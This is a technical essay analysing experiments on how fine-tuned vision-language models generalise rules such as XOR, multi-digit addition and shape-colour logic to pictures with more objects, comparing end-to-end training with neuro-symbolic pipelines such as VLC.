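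Of course, a model might use the last three digits, or the first and the fifth. To check every possibility at once, one can use a fact that Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, apply to a different problem: any function of a bit string is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of its positions. Write +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1, in the digits and in the answers, so that XOR becomes multiplication. If f(x) is the model's answer to string x, the weight on a set S of positions is

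λ(S) = average over all strings of f(x) × (product of the digits in S).

This weight is 1 if the model always answers with the XOR of the digits in S, −1 if it always gives the opposite answer, and 0 if its answers agree with that XOR exactly half the time. Five digits have 32 subsets, including the empty one. The accuracy that Chen and colleagues report equals ½(1 + λ), where λ is the weight on the full set, so it reflects only that weight. A score of 46.55% corresponds to a weight of about −0.07.

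If the model always gives the same answer to the same string, the squares of the 32 weights add up to 1, so nearly all the weight must lie on other subsets. It might lie mostly on one, such as the first three digits, or be spread thinly over many. With 3,000 pictures, sampling error in each weight would be only about 0.02, so a dominant subset would be easy to see. The calculation needs only the model's answers and the digits in each picture, but Chen and colleagues give just the overall accuracy for XOR, so it is unknown which kind of failure they found.

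An older experiment on text shows how an average can hide a pattern in a model's errors. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on the parity of 30-bit strings (whether the number of ones is odd or even). The training strings contained between 10 and 20 ones. The model scored 100% on new strings of that kind and about 50% on strings with fewer or more ones. But when the researchers plotted accuracy against the number of ones, it jumped between 0% and nearly 100%. The model's answers were far from random, but they did not track parity. It tended to give one answer when a string had many more ones than zeros and the other when it had many more zeros.

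### Why transformers find parity hard

The language model in a VLM and, usually, its vision encoder are transformers, which combine information from different positions by attention, a weighted average over those positions. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a simplified transformer, in which each attention step picks out a single position, cannot compute parity with a fixed number of layers, as *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts. David Chiang and Peter Cholak later designed by hand a more realistic transformer that can, but found that ordinary training did not arrive at their solution.

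Hahn and Rofin explain this gap between what a transformer can compute and what it learns using average sensitivity. For a function of n bits, this is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all strings. Parity has an average sensitivity of n, the highest possible value. The value grows only roughly as √n for majority, which asks whether there are more ones than zeros, and is 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

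When attention averages over n positions, changing one bit moves the average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, later layers have to magnify that small change until it flips the answer, and the magnification has to grow with n. A transformer's layer normalisation can do this because it divides a set of values by their standard deviation. When the standard deviation is tiny, this makes small differences large, but it also magnifies the effects of small errors in the weights.

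Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about how fragile such a solution must be. They write T_θ(x) for the output of a transformer with weights θ, add a random change Δ of size ρ to the weights, and measure

sharpness = average over x and Δ of (T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))².

If a wide transformer computes parity with outputs of +1 and −1, its sharpness is at least about 1 on sufficiently long inputs, however small ρ is. The sharpness would be that large if the output had collapsed to 0, halfway between the two answers. A model can therefore be very close to the right weights and still fail once the input is long enough. When Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and the other functions they tried, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose.

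The theory also suggests which of the 4.3 billion labellings a model is likely to learn. Training tends to settle in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights have less effect, and these regions correspond to less sensitive functions. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of the table of a random ten-bit function and let them fill in the rest, the completed functions were less sensitive than the originals. On five digits, XOR has a sensitivity of 5, XOR of the first three digits has 3, and always giving the same answer has 0. A bias toward less sensitive functions would therefore make a model less likely to learn the correct rule, XOR of all five digits.

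I would not lean on the theory too heavily for the step from three digits to five, though.

The theorem applies to encoders in the limit of very long inputs, whereas the language model in a VLM is a decoder, which reads its input in one direction. The small transformers in the experiments learned parity at lengths of up to 30 bits when they trained on those lengths. Five digits is short by comparison, and the lack of five-digit training examples remains the simplest explanation for the failure.

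The theory is more useful for explaining why a wider range of training lengths may not be enough. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned language models with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters on strings of many lengths, up to about 20 bits, and tested them on strings of up to 40 bits. At every model size, accuracy fell on strings longer than those used in training. The researchers suspect that the models count the ones all at once and then compare the count with learned cut-offs. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites later work that found a similar shortcut. One layer had memorised which counts are odd, so nothing ensures that it is correct for counts that never occurred in training.

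Anil and colleagues also found that models with the same architecture, training data and final loss on training-length strings could perform very differently on longer strings if they were trained with different learning rates or batch sizes. Chen and colleagues report one learning rate and one batch size, so other settings might have given a different five-digit score.

### Writing out the intermediate steps

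Parity becomes much easier if the model writes down the running result after each bit. For 1, 0, 1, 1 it would write 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last bit is the answer. Each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays the same however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found that sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

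*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) shows a different benefit. The answer in its problem is the parity of a hidden subset of the bits, and the model has to discover which bits belong to that subset. With 32 relevant bits out of 64, there are nearly 2 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so a model that has most of the subset right is no more accurate than one that has it all wrong. The training signal therefore provides very little guidance towards the correct subset.

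Kim and Suzuki prove that, when the gradients contain small errors, training on final answers alone can take a very large number of steps. If the training data also include the correct parities of smaller groups of bits, their one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update. In their experiments with 64-bit strings, which agree with this, the model trained only on final answers did no better than guessing. A model that received the correct intermediate results during training solved the task. A model that had to build on its own intermediate results failed because early mistakes led to errors in later steps. Adding a check that blocked uninformative steps fixed this problem.

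Kim and Suzuki study a different difficulty from the one that made the VLM fail. Chen and colleagues' model learned the training task from final answers alone, with only three digits, all of which affect the answer. Kim and Suzuki tested on strings of the same length as in training, so their result concerns learning parity and does not show whether the learned steps work on longer strings.

When Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models to write out the running parity, accuracy still fell on longer strings. The models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which should have been no harder than in training, apparently because they attended to the wrong bit. Prompting a 128-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning it worked better. The researchers phrased parity as a series of coin flips and showed the model a few short worked solutions. It could then write out solutions for up to 20 flips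 with accuracy well above chance.

The format of the steps matters as well. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), each step contains a pointer to the current bit, the value of that bit and the parity so far, which makes it easier for the model to find the right bit. Models trained on up to 30 bits could use this procedure on longer strings, but at around 55 bits success depended on the random seed.

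### Parity in pictures

The closest counterpart with images is Visual Parity, a task from *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (Madan, Haresh and colleagues, 2026). Each picture shows switches scattered over a canvas, and the model has to say whether the number of pressed switches is odd or even. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pictures with 2 to 10 switches and tested it on pictures with up to 20. The model did well on pictures with up to 10 switches, but its accuracy fell sharply on pictures with more.

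Chen and colleagues trained on pictures of only one size, whereas this training set contained nine sizes. The model here also learned to describe the positions to look at before giving its answer, so its training was not end-to-end, but it still failed to extend the rule.

Madan and colleagues compared it with a much smaller specialised model that processes one part of the picture at a time. At each step, this model receives a sharp view of a small area and a blurred view of a larger area around it, updates its memory, and selects the next area. It remained highly accurate on pictures with more switches than in training. A version with the same kind of memory that received the whole picture at once became less accurate, so step-by-step memory was not enough without the narrow view.

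The specialised model trained on sequences of glimpses from a program that knew where the switches were, and it also learned to report whether the switch in view was pressed. Its success is good evidence that parity over a picture can extend to more objects if the model handles them one at a time. Because the model had so much help, its success is not evidence that a model would find this procedure from final answers alone. It is also unclear how many of the VLM's errors came from perception. When Madan and colleagues gave the task to larger commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, some errors came from missed switches and others from mistakes in keeping track of the result.

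Accuracy does not always collapse when images contain more objects. In *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition in Vision* (2025), VLMs fine-tuned on pictures of towers with 2 to 4 blocks did as well on towers of 5 to 7 blocks as models fine-tuned on the taller towers. In *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning*, Park, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) trained VLMs on easy versions of tasks such as reading tables and navigating grids. Having the model first convert the image to text was important for success on the harder versions. Neither study used parity, where missing one object reverses the answer.

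### Larger models

Chen and colleagues tested pretrained VLMs of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models did better on addition and KandLogic but no better on five-digit XOR.

Better digit reading did not improve the models' answers either. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of five-digit XOR pictures in which the model could list every digit correctly rose by 19%. If the models had been applying XOR to the digits they could read, their answers should have improved at least somewhat.

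Model size helps with addition but not with XOR, although both depend on every digit. This may be because pretraining text contains far more worked sums than long XORs, but Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their result fits the earlier finding that fine-tuned language models of very different sizes all failed to extend parity to longer inputs, but it applies to models that were not required to write out any steps. In the experiments of Anil and colleagues, prompting with written steps was the approach that improved with scale. A 32-billion-parameter VLM might well solve five-digit XOR if it first listed the digits and then updated the result one digit at a time.

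## Another model, other shifts: where the result changes

Most of the evidence so far that fine-tuning fails to carry a rule over to larger pictures comes from one backbone (the pretrained model an experiment starts from) and one kind of shift. Chen and colleagues also ran the object-count test with InternVL3.5-8B, a VLM about the same size as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, again fine-tuning it end to end on the smallest pictures and testing it on larger ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

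| Task | Small | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd | 92.67 | 37.93 | 13.47 |
| MNLogic | 99.90 | 47.87 | 53.57 |
| KandLogic | 99.97 | 95.30 | 97.67 |

InternVL's learning transferred partly on addition, not at all on XOR, and almost completely on the shape task. Its average across the three tasks with five objects is 60.37%, compared with 37.79% for Qwen, but this average doesn't reflect InternVL's performance on any single task well.

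The XOR scores are much the same as before, close to 50%, as one would expect if three-digit pictures don't determine the answers for longer rows. Both backbones score slightly below 50% on five digits and slightly above 50% on seven, which may be a coincidence.

On addition, InternVL's 37.93% is fifteen times Qwen's 2.53%. This result eases the doubt about answer length, because InternVL must have written over a thousand correct answers longer than any in its training data. Fine-tuning on short answers therefore doesn't always prevent a model from writing longer ones.

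InternVL's accuracy still fell much further than a constant misreading rate would predict. If the model always added correctly on the small pictures, its score of 92.67% means it misread about 1.3% of the digits. The same rate would give 88% on five-digit sums and 84% on seven-digit sums. If the errors are instead spread over the columns, the scores correspond to getting about 97% of columns right in three-digit sums, 82% in five-digit sums and 75% in seven-digit sums. So the model does worse on each column of a longer sum, besides having more columns to get wrong. It is unclear whether it misreads the digits or mishandles the carries.

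### Does the shape score show a learned rule?

The KandLogic result is the strongest evidence so far that end-to-end fine-tuning can teach a rule that works on larger pictures. Before accepting it, we should check whether something simpler than the rule could produce the same scores. The following analysis is not in Chen and colleagues' paper.

The rule requires objects of the same shape to share a colour. There are only three shapes, so a True picture can contain at most three kinds of object, where a kind is a combination of shape and colour, such as a red square. Seven objects drawn at random include, on average, about five of the nine possible kinds. A seven-object picture that looks varied is almost certainly False, so a model could do well by judging variety without comparing any two objects.

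The next table shows how well this would work, assuming the generator draws shapes and colours uniformly and then filters the pictures so that half the answers are True.

| Method, % correct | Three objects | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| True if there are at most two kinds | 69 | 58 | 53 |
| True if there are at most three kinds | 50 | 92 | 99 |
| Fine-tuned InternVL3.5-8B | 99.97 | 95.30 | 97.67 |
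| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.97 | 64.28 | 57.76 |

Answering True whenever a picture contains at most three kinds of object does about as well as InternVL on larger pictures. But a model has no reason to learn this cut-off from the training pictures, because each has only three objects and the answer would always be True. The cut-off that best fits the training pictures is two kinds, and it does badly on larger pictures, where most of the True ones contain three kinds. Qwen's falling scores look a little like the two-kind cut-off's scores in the table.

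A method that only counts kinds will also get some pictures wrong. Two red squares, a blue square and two yellow circles make only three kinds, but the answer is False because the squares differ in colour. Under the same assumptions, False pictures with three kinds or fewer make up about 8% of the five-object set, so no method that uses only the number of kinds can score above 92%. InternVL scored 95.30%, which is above that limit by several times the sampling error. Such pictures make up only about 1% of the seven-object set, so its score of 97.67% there is only weak evidence of whether it gets them right.

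A more plausible explanation is that InternVL looks for two objects with the same shape and different colours. One such pair makes the answer False whatever else is in the picture, so a model that learned to spot these pairs among three objects could use the same method on seven. XOR has no such shortcut because every digit can reverse the answer.

False pictures with more objects also tend to have more clashing pairs. Under uniform draws, they average 1.2 with three objects, 2.4 with five and 4.7 with seven, so a model that overlooks some clashes will usually still find one. This might be why InternVL did slightly better on seven objects than on five, although the variety cue would also improve its results.

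Looking for clashes is the same as applying the KandLogic rule, so a model that did it reliably would have learned the rule. If InternVL learned it, the three-object pictures alone don't explain why, because Qwen reached the same 99.97% on such pictures and then fell to 64.28% on five objects. The difference could come from the backbones' pretraining, the fine-tuning settings or chance differences between training runs.

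A test that holds variety constant would help to decide. One picture could show seven objects, all red squares, blue triangles or yellow circles, and another could show seven that are red squares, blue squares or yellow circles. Both pictures have three kinds of object and three colours, but the first is True and the second is False. A model that relied on the number of kinds would give the same answer for both.

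### How many answers are True?

All of this depends on the larger test sets being balanced between True and False. If they came from unfiltered random draws, a model that always answered False would score 92% on five objects and 99% on seven, close to InternVL's 95.30% and 97.67%. InternVL's score on seven objects would then be almost no evidence that it had learned the rule, since a model could score slightly higher without using the picture.

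Chen and colleagues do not report the proportion of True answers, but another of their systems provides some indirect evidence that it is above 1% in the seven-object set. In that system, the pretrained Qwen model lists the objects and a circuit (a network of logical AND, OR and NOT operations) applies the rule exactly. It scored 92.21% on seven objects. If only 1% of those pictures were True, errors on them could lower its accuracy by only about one percentage point. The remaining errors, nearly seven points, would have to come from False pictures that Qwen misread in a way that removed every clash, which should be rare when the average False picture contains nearly five clashes.

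The seven-object set therefore probably contains many more True pictures than random draws would give, which makes InternVL's result more meaningful. This is not conclusive, because some of the system's errors could be lists that its program failed to interpret. We also don't know the exact proportions or how any balancing was done. If the researchers built the True pictures separately instead of filtering random ones, the mix of kinds could differ from the one assumed in the table, and the 92% ceiling could change too. Chen and colleagues released the answer and the list of objects for every picture, so anyone could settle both points by counting.

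### Red digits, tilted digits and unfamiliar shapes

Chen and colleagues also tested appearance shifts, in which the objects change colour, rotation or shape but their number stays the same. They ran these tests on the Qwen models they had fine-tuned on the smallest pictures.

| Task | Change | Original pictures | Changed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd | Red digits | 79.65 | 78.77 |
| MNAdd | Rotation by 10 degrees | 79.65 | 63.57 |
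| MNLogic | Red digits | 99.83 | 99.43 |
| MNLogic | Rotation by 10 degrees | 99.83 | 99.70 |
| KandLogic | Unseen colours | 99.97 | 79.83 |
| KandLogic | Unseen shapes | 99.97 | 72.88 |

Turning the digits red made almost no difference. The 0.88-point drop on addition could be sampling error. On XOR, the model stayed above 99% with both changes, although it did no better than chance when the row had two more digits.

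The XOR result shows that the fine-tuned model doesn't rely on the exact look of the digits to read zeros and ones. It isn't evidence that the model applies XOR, since eight stored answers would produce the same result.

Rotation lowered accuracy on addition by 16 points. More frequent misreading is enough to explain the drop. If the model always added correctly, it would have to misread about 7.3% of the rotated digits, compared with 3.7% of the upright ones. A small tilt would plausibly matter more here than in XOR, where the model only has to tell a 0 from a 1. Addition uses all ten digits, so there are many more pairs to confuse, and one misread digit usually makes the sum wrong.

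Rotation roughly doubled the estimated misreading rate and left 63.57% of the sums correct. The object-count shift, which added two digits to each number, left only 2.53% correct. Misreading alone could explain the second result only if adding digits impaired reading much more than rotation did.

Unlike a change in a digit's colour, the KandLogic changes affect properties that the rule uses. A red 7 has the same value as any other 7, and the addition rule uses only the value. A green square, however, would have a colour that never appeared in the training pictures, so a table of answers for the 165 combinations of familiar objects would have no entry for it. The KandLogic rule would still apply, because it depends only on whether colours and shapes match, not on which ones they are.

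The model scored 79.83% with unseen colours and 72.88% with unseen shapes, well above chance, but a model could come close to these scores without making full use of the new objects. For example, a model that cannot distinguish the new colours at all can still answer True when all three objects differ in shape, since then no two of them can clash, and False otherwise. If half the labels are True and there are three new colours drawn uniformly, like the old ones, this method scores 74%, only about six points below the fine-tuned model.

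For unseen shapes, the corresponding method uses colour alone, answering True when all three objects have the same colour and False otherwise. Under similar assumptions, it scores about 62%, and the fine-tuned model scored about 11 points higher. These calculations make 79.83% weaker evidence of a working comparison than it looks, though they do not show that the model ignored the new colours or shapes.

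Part of the drop could also come from perception or wording. Two new colours might be hard to tell apart, for instance. The prompt also lists the possible shapes and colours by name. If the researchers left this list unchanged, it no longer matched the picture, and if they updated it, it contained words that were not in the fine-tuning data. Testing whether the model can say which objects match, without asking it to apply the rule, would help separate these causes.

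### Driving scenes with unfamiliar answers

Coloured shapes on a plain background look very different from the images VLMs process in practice, so Chen and colleagues added SDD-OIA, a driving task with more realistic pictures. Bortolotti and colleagues created it as a synthetic replacement for a collection of real dashcam images, using 3D software to render the traffic scenes.

Each scene has 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether there is a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian. Traffic rules turn these into decisions about going forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. A red light, a stop sign or an obstacle means the car must stop. A green light, traffic to follow or a clear road allows it to go forward, unless it must stop.

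The task has 6,820 training scenes, 1,464 validation scenes and 1,464 test scenes of the same kind. Another 1,000 scenes form the out-of-distribution test, and their correct answers are combinations of the four actions that were never the correct answer in training. For example, some training scenes might allow the car to go forward or turn left and others might allow it to go forward or turn right, while the out-of-distribution scenes allow all three.

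Chen and colleagues chart the fine-tuned model's gap between the two tests but don't list its scores, so the gap can't be compared exactly with those for digits and shapes.

The gap would be hard to interpret even with exact figures, because this split changes more than the look of the scenes. The SDD-OIA generator first picks the answer, a configuration of actions, then picks concepts that lead to it under the traffic rules, and finally renders a scene with those concepts. Holding out a configuration therefore also holds out every combination of concepts that leads to it. The rule stays the same, so this is still a covariate shift, but the test scenes contain new combinations of lights, signs and road users, and they all require configurations of actions that did not appear in training.

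The new answers are themselves difficult to produce, because fine-tuning never makes the held-out configurations more probable. If an answer counts as correct only when all four actions are right, a model that reproduces only the configurations it has seen will score zero, however well it recognises the scene. A model that predicts each action separately could do much better. Scoring each action separately would show whether the model gets most of each answer right and fails only to combine the parts.

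Reasoning shortcuts are possible here too, since a model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop correctly. Bortolotti and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on the actions alone and measured it with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. The network scored 0.93 on the actions but 0.44 on the concepts. They caution that their method of extracting concepts from the network adds noise, so the concept score may be too low.

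Their own out-of-distribution test on SDD-OIA, which differs from the one Chen and colleagues ran, puts the model in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The network's F1 score for actions fell from 0.93 to 0.47, while that of a classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained image-text model, fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Because the emergency changes the correct action for some scenes, the network's drop does not show that it had failed to learn the original traffic rules.

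### Which changes break which tasks

A fine-tuned model's performance on a new picture seems to depend mostly on whether the picture's list of objects is new, and much less on how the picture looks. Red digits leave the list unchanged and barely reduce performance. Rotation also leaves the list unchanged, and the losses it causes on addition are about what we would expect if the model read the digits less accurately. Unseen colours and shapes add new entries to the list, and the Qwen model then loses 20 to 27 points on KandLogic even though the number of objects stays the same.

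Adding objects lowers accuracy the most, but the size of the drop depends on both the rule and the backbone. XOR fell to chance with both backbones. On addition, Qwen lost almost all of its accuracy, while InternVL kept more than a third of its accuracy on five-digit sums. On KandLogic, Qwen lost most of its ability and InternVL kept nearly all of it. Four of the six combinations of backbone and task collapsed on larger pictures, so the claim that fine-tuning does not reliably teach the rule still holds. InternVL's result on KandLogic conflicts with the stronger claim that end-to-end fine-tuning never produces behaviour that extends to more objects, unless the larger KandLogic sets are badly unbalanced.

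Other groups' results differ between switches and block towers, which fits this dependence on the task. In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues ask whether VLMs can combine abilities across tasks, or across text and images, under out-of-distribution conditions. This kind of novelty is closer to the held-out configurations in SDD-OIA than to longer rows of digits. Their study includes models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded when the outputs it produces are correct. A model might combine two familiar skills and still be unable to apply either to more objects, or the reverse, so success on one kind of test does not reliably predict success on the other.

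## Separating seeing from rule-following

The evidence that misreading can't explain the drop on larger pictures has so far relied on estimates of how often the fine-tuned model misreads. A more direct check is to have a VLM report what is in the picture and something else apply the rule. If applying the rule can't introduce mistakes, every wrong answer must come from the VLM's report.

### Three ways to divide the work

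Chen and colleagues built a system of this kind, called VLC. Its VLM receives the picture and a question about the concepts, which are the properties the rule refers to. For addition, the question is what the two numbers are, and the prompt includes five worked examples to show the form of the answer. If the VLM writes "640, 280", a program converts the numbers to binary, 1010000000 and 0100011000, and feeds the bits into a logical circuit. The circuit adds them column by column, carrying where necessary, and outputs 1110011000, which the program converts back to decimal as 920.

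A compiler builds the circuit from logical formulas that the researchers supply for each task. The circuit has no learned weights, and the VLM's training signal never passes through it. For KandLogic, the circuit's inputs are comparisons, such as whether objects 1 and 2 have the same colour, so the system must compare the VLM's descriptions before the circuit runs.

In *Prism* (2024), a VLM describes the picture in writing, and a language model then answers the question from that description. Chen and colleagues used the same VLM and reading prompts as in VLC, with the text-only Qwen2.5-7B for the reasoning.

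The third system, *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023), uses a code-writing model to turn the question into a Python program that calls vision models. A Python interpreter then runs the program. Chen and colleagues tested a version in which GPT-4o wrote one program per task. The programs often called both GroundingDINO, a model that locates objects, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers without any fine-tuning.

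| Task | System | Small | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd | VLC | 54.62 | 57.79 | 52.06 |
| MNAdd | Prism | 50.22 | 46.21 | 30.69 |
| MNAdd | ViperGPT | 19.71 | 1.92 | 0.04 |
| MNLogic | VLC | 97.37 | 72.78 | 60.31 |
| MNLogic | Prism | 51.06 | 50.19 | 50.53 |
| MNLogic | ViperGPT | 85.66 | 45.36 | 42.74 |
| KandLogic | VLC | 95.97 | 89.97 | 92.21 |
| KandLogic | Prism | 58.30 | 55.06 | 56.35 |
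| KandLogic | ViperGPT | 96.56 | 91.18 | 84.70 |

VLC averages 73.51% on five objects and 68.19% on seven, while the model fine-tuned end to end stays below 38% on both. On the small pictures, the fine-tuned model does better, scoring 93.15% to VLC's 82.65%.

VLC's XOR scores also show that a drop in accuracy does not prove a model lacks the rule. VLC applies XOR perfectly to any list it receives, so the 37 points it loses between three digits and seven come entirely from errors in reading the digits. With InternVL3.5-8B as the VLM, the loss is only about 8 points, and the lowest of VLC's nine scores is 78.70%.

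GPT-4o wrote correct programs for the addition task, but ViperGPT still did poorly because GroundingDINO failed to pick out the separate digits, at least in the examples that Chen and colleagues show. Some of ViperGPT's other results are harder to explain. With InternVL, it scored 50.37% on KandLogic pictures with three objects and 94.33% on those with seven. This could happen if the program answered False too readily and the seven-object set contained few True pictures, which is another reason to doubt that the set is balanced.

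### The same list with two kinds of reasoning

Prism and VLC start from nearly identical readings, so the difference between their scores comes almost entirely from how they apply the rule. On three-digit XOR, the VLM lists every digit correctly in about 97% of pictures. From those lists, the circuit gets 97.37% of the answers right, while the language model gets 51.06%. The language model does much better on addition, but its gap with the circuit widens from 4 points to 21 as the numbers get longer.

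Qwen2.5-7B's result doesn't show that language models can't compute the XOR of three digits, because the prompt told the model to output only the answer, which left it no chance to write out the running parity. The prompt also contained no worked examples. The pretrained VLM, which had five, scored 71.73% on the same pictures while handling both the seeing and the rule-following itself.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a larger language model would help Prism. Adding 29 billion parameters improved its answers on addition and KandLogic, but improved those on five-digit XOR by only 2%. They kept the same ban on explanations, so the test measures how well larger models compute XOR in a single step.

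### What three-digit pictures can teach

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the smallest pictures again, this time to output the concepts. For a picture of 1, 0, 0, the model learned to write the three digits, whereas the end-to-end version had learned to write the answer, 1. They put the new model into VLC and tested it on larger pictures.

Each cell in the next table gives the score before and after this fine-tuning. Concept accuracy is the percentage of pictures in which the VLM gets every concept right, and task accuracy is the percentage of correct final answers.

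| Task | Measure | Small | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLogic | Concept accuracy | 97.10 → 99.80 | 64.50 → 88.39 | 48.76 → 74.90 |
| MNLogic | Task accuracy | 97.37 → 99.80 | 72.78 → 90.54 | 60.31 → 83.77 |
| KandLogic | Concept accuracy | 91.49 → 99.97 | 72.97 → 96.50 | 62.43 → 85.75 |
| KandLogic | Task accuracy | 95.97 → 100.00 | 89.97 → 99.22 | 92.21 → 97.37 |

Training on three-digit pictures raised concept accuracy on five digits by 24 points when the labels were the digits themselves, but left the model at chance on five digits when the labels were their XOR. Small pictures therefore contain information that helps with larger ones, but whether the model learns it depends on the labels.

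Chen and colleagues suggest that the features a model uses for recognition are more stable across pictures than those it uses for reasoning. The structure of the two outputs may also matter. Each item in a list depends on one digit in the picture, so a longer row means repeating a familiar operation more times, while an XOR answer depends on all the digits at once. The concept-trained model also wrote lists longer than any in its training data, which is further evidence that an unfamiliar answer length alone doesn't make a fine-tuned model fail.

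However, the improvement in reading carries over less to pictures with more digits. On addition, concept training raised concept accuracy by 32 points with six digits in the picture, 11 points with ten and 1 point with fourteen.

Chen and colleagues did not run the control of asking the answer-trained model to list the digits in larger pictures. If it could still list them about as well as the concept-trained model, passing its lists to the circuit would give about 90% on five-digit XOR, and its own score of 46.55% would clearly reflect a failure to apply the rule. If its lists were poor, training on answers would have damaged its ability to read the digits.

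The results are more mixed when the pictures' appearance changes. On KandLogic pictures with unseen colours, concept-trained VLC scored 98.11% and the answer-trained model scored 79.83%. With unseen shapes, they scored 80.62% and 72.88%. The circuit can't have caused VLC's 19-point loss on unseen shapes, so the VLM must have described many of them wrongly. Much of the answer-trained model's loss on these shapes may also be perceptual.

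Reading is an even larger obstacle in the SDD-OIA driving scenes. Before fine-tuning, the VLM never got all 21 concepts in a scene right. Afterwards, it did so in 37.33% of ordinary test scenes and 31.92% of scenes with unfamiliar combinations of actions. If errors were independent, a model that got each concept right 95% of the time would get all 21 right in only about 34% of scenes.

### When two misreadings cancel

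In the XOR rows of the table, task accuracy on larger pictures is higher than concept accuracy. This can happen because a wrong list sometimes has the right XOR. If the VLM reads 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 as 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, it makes two mistakes, but both lists contain three ones, so the XOR of both is 1.

The same cancellation is behind the earlier formula for the cost of misreading m digits, each independently with probability p. Give every correctly read digit the value +1 and every flipped digit −1. The product of these values is +1 when the number of flips is even, which is exactly when the XOR is right. Each value averages (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, so the product averages (1 − 2p)^m. This average is also the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one. Since those two probabilities add up to 1,

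task accuracy = (1 + (1 − 2p)^m) / 2.

Under the same assumption, concept accuracy is (1 − p)^m, so we can calculate p from the measured concept accuracy and check the formula against the measured task accuracy.

| VLM in VLC | Digits | Implied p | Predicted task accuracy | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Five | 8.4% | 69.9 | 72.78 |
| Pretrained | Seven | 9.8% | 60.9 | 60.31 |
| Concept-trained | Five | 2.4% | 88.9 | 90.54 |
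| Concept-trained | Seven | 4.0% | 77.7 | 83.77 |

The formula fits the pretrained model well on seven digits but is 6 points too low for the concept-trained model. Some of the concept-trained model's errors are probably not independent flips. For example, writing two neighbouring digits in the wrong order makes the list wrong but leaves the XOR unchanged.

KandLogic tolerates misreadings in a different way, since misreading one object rarely removes every clash from a large False picture. This probably explains why VLC answered 92.21% of these pictures correctly even though the pretrained VLM read only 62.43% of them perfectly.

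Chen and colleagues also took correct concept labels, flipped each one with a chosen probability, and ran the circuit on the result. With no labels flipped, every answer was right. As the probability of flipping increased, both accuracies fell, but task accuracy never fell below concept accuracy, because a fully correct list of labels always produces a correct answer.

### How fair is the comparison?

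VLC has a large advantage over the end-to-end model because the researchers wrote the rule into it. Their formula for XOR covers any number of digits, and the compiler builds a larger circuit for a longer row, so VLC cannot get the rule wrong when the row grows from three digits to five. This makes VLC a good control for locating errors, but it is not a fair competitor to the end-to-end model.

The concept-trained version also had more detailed labels. It was given three labelled digits for each XOR picture, while the end-to-end model was given one answer. A closer comparison would train a VLM on the same labels to write the digits and then the answer, with no circuit. If that model succeeded on five digits, the concept labels would explain the success. It might well fail, since the VLM trained on Visual Parity wrote down where to look before answering and still lost accuracy as the number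 of switches increased.

Any program that executes the rule exactly could replace the circuit. When Chen and colleagues used a few lines of Python for XOR instead, the results were nearly identical.

Someone still has to supply that program, and rules are usually written in prose. Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to turn English descriptions into logical formulas, using five wordings for each task. They measured how many formulas compiled and how often the valid ones agreed with the true rule across all combinations of inputs.

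| Task | Compiled (%) | Agreement with the true rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLogic | 100 | 80.00 |
| SDD-OIA | 100 | 50.70 |
| KandLogic | 80 | 45.31 |
| MNAdd | 40 | 0.49 |

The KandLogic figure is worse than it looks, because a formula that always gave False would already agree with the rule more than half the time. The rule for three objects has six yes-or-no inputs, which makes 64 combinations, and its answer is False for 37 (58%) of them.

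These scores probably reflect a 7-billion-parameter model's ability to write Boolean formulas more than the difficulty of the translation. In the ViperGPT experiments, GPT-4o wrote correct Python programs for all three tasks from the English prompts, but CodeLlama-13B got addition and KandLogic wrong.

VLC's results show that an exact rule stays exact when the pictures change, but they don't show that a network can't learn such a rule. On seven-object KandLogic pictures, InternVL fine-tuned on answers alone scored 97.67%, close to the 97.97% for VLC with InternVL as its VLM.

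### The right rule with the wrong concepts

VLC also avoids the reasoning shortcuts that Bortolotti and colleagues designed rsbench to study, in which a system reaches right answers through wrong concepts. Many neuro-symbolic systems are open to these shortcuts because they build in the correct rule and train the perception part from final answers alone. VLC's VLM can already recognise digits, or learns to from labels.

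Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a way to count these shortcuts. Write g for the true concepts in a picture, α(g) for the concepts the network reports, and β for the rule. The network fits the training data perfectly whenever

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training.

For the XOR of three digits, g can be any of eight strings, four with each answer. For each one, the network can output any of the four strings with the right answer, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to fit the data, only one of which identifies every digit correctly. Adding more pictures of the same eight strings doesn't reduce this number.

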